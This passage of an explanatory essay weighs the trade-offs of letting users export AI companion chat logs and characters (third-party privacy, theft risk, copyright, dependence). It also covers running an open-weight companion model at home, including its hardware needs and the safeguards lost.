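The woman's chat log may contain other people's secrets, such as a friend's miscarriage or a colleague's drinking, and neither of them agreed to share these with a second company. Under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of others. A provider could interpret this so broadly that nobody would get a useful file. It would be better to give her the whole log, which she wrote and has already seen, and to limit how the new provider may use it, for example for training models or advertising.

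The file is also attractive to thieves and blackmailers, because anyone who gets into her account can request years of confidences in one download. Short-lived links and a second login reduce this risk, but someone in hospital could miss a link that expires after 24 hours. The provider could let her request a new file easily, as Anthropic does, and warn her through a second channel whenever someone asks for one.

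Copyright makes a companion harder to move when it is a famous character. KQED reports that Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 over unauthorised use of Disney's characters. A user who has written her own description of such a character may own some of the wording but not the character, and the new provider may refuse to host the character. She could still take her side of the conversations.

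Portability can preserve an attachment that is harming someone, which is its hardest drawback to judge. Chen, the Doubao user who called her own use an addiction, tried two other services after losing her character. Better portability tools would have made those attempts more successful. A teenager barred from one app could also move a character to another with weaker checks. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend portability and user-controlled memory, along with technical and emotional support for leaving. An export page could offer a plain archive as well as a file for import, so that someone who wants to stop can keep the record without restarting the relationship.

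Refusing to let people take their data to another provider would be a poor way to address dependence, because it would keep attached users with their current provider even if that provider exploits them.

### Running a model at home

EshAlora argues that people can count on a companion to stay the same only when its weights and memories are on their own drive. A user who downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as she has a computer that runs it. No company can retire it, add a filter or sell the chats.

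The hardware she needs depends mostly on the size of the model. Developers commonly compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, for home use. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up about 4 GB. The conversation also takes up memory. At 130 kilobytes per token, which is typical for one common design of this size, 32,000 tokens need another 4.2 GB. The total is a little over 8 GB, so a gaming PC with a 12 GB graphics card could run the model comfortably. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB before the conversation starts, which is more than one ordinary gaming card can hold.

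Installing a small model has become fairly easy, and free programs handle most of the work. Making it a good companion takes longer, because the user has to write the instructions, set up a memory that brings back the right things and keep backups. To use it on her phone away from home, she also has to make her home computer reachable without exposing it to strangers. A smaller model will often write less well than the service she left, and compressing the model can make its writing slightly worse.

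Running a model at home doesn't recover a companion whose weights the provider never released. Someone who misses GPT-4o would have to start again with a different model, just as she would on another company's service. At home, though, she would have to do so only once, unless she chose to change models again.

She would also lose any protection the provider offered. For example, nothing would direct her to a crisis line unless she or the developer had set that up. An adult who mainly fears losing a companion may accept this. A disabled person who relies on a model to communicate may find a small model at home most useful as a backup when the main service fails.
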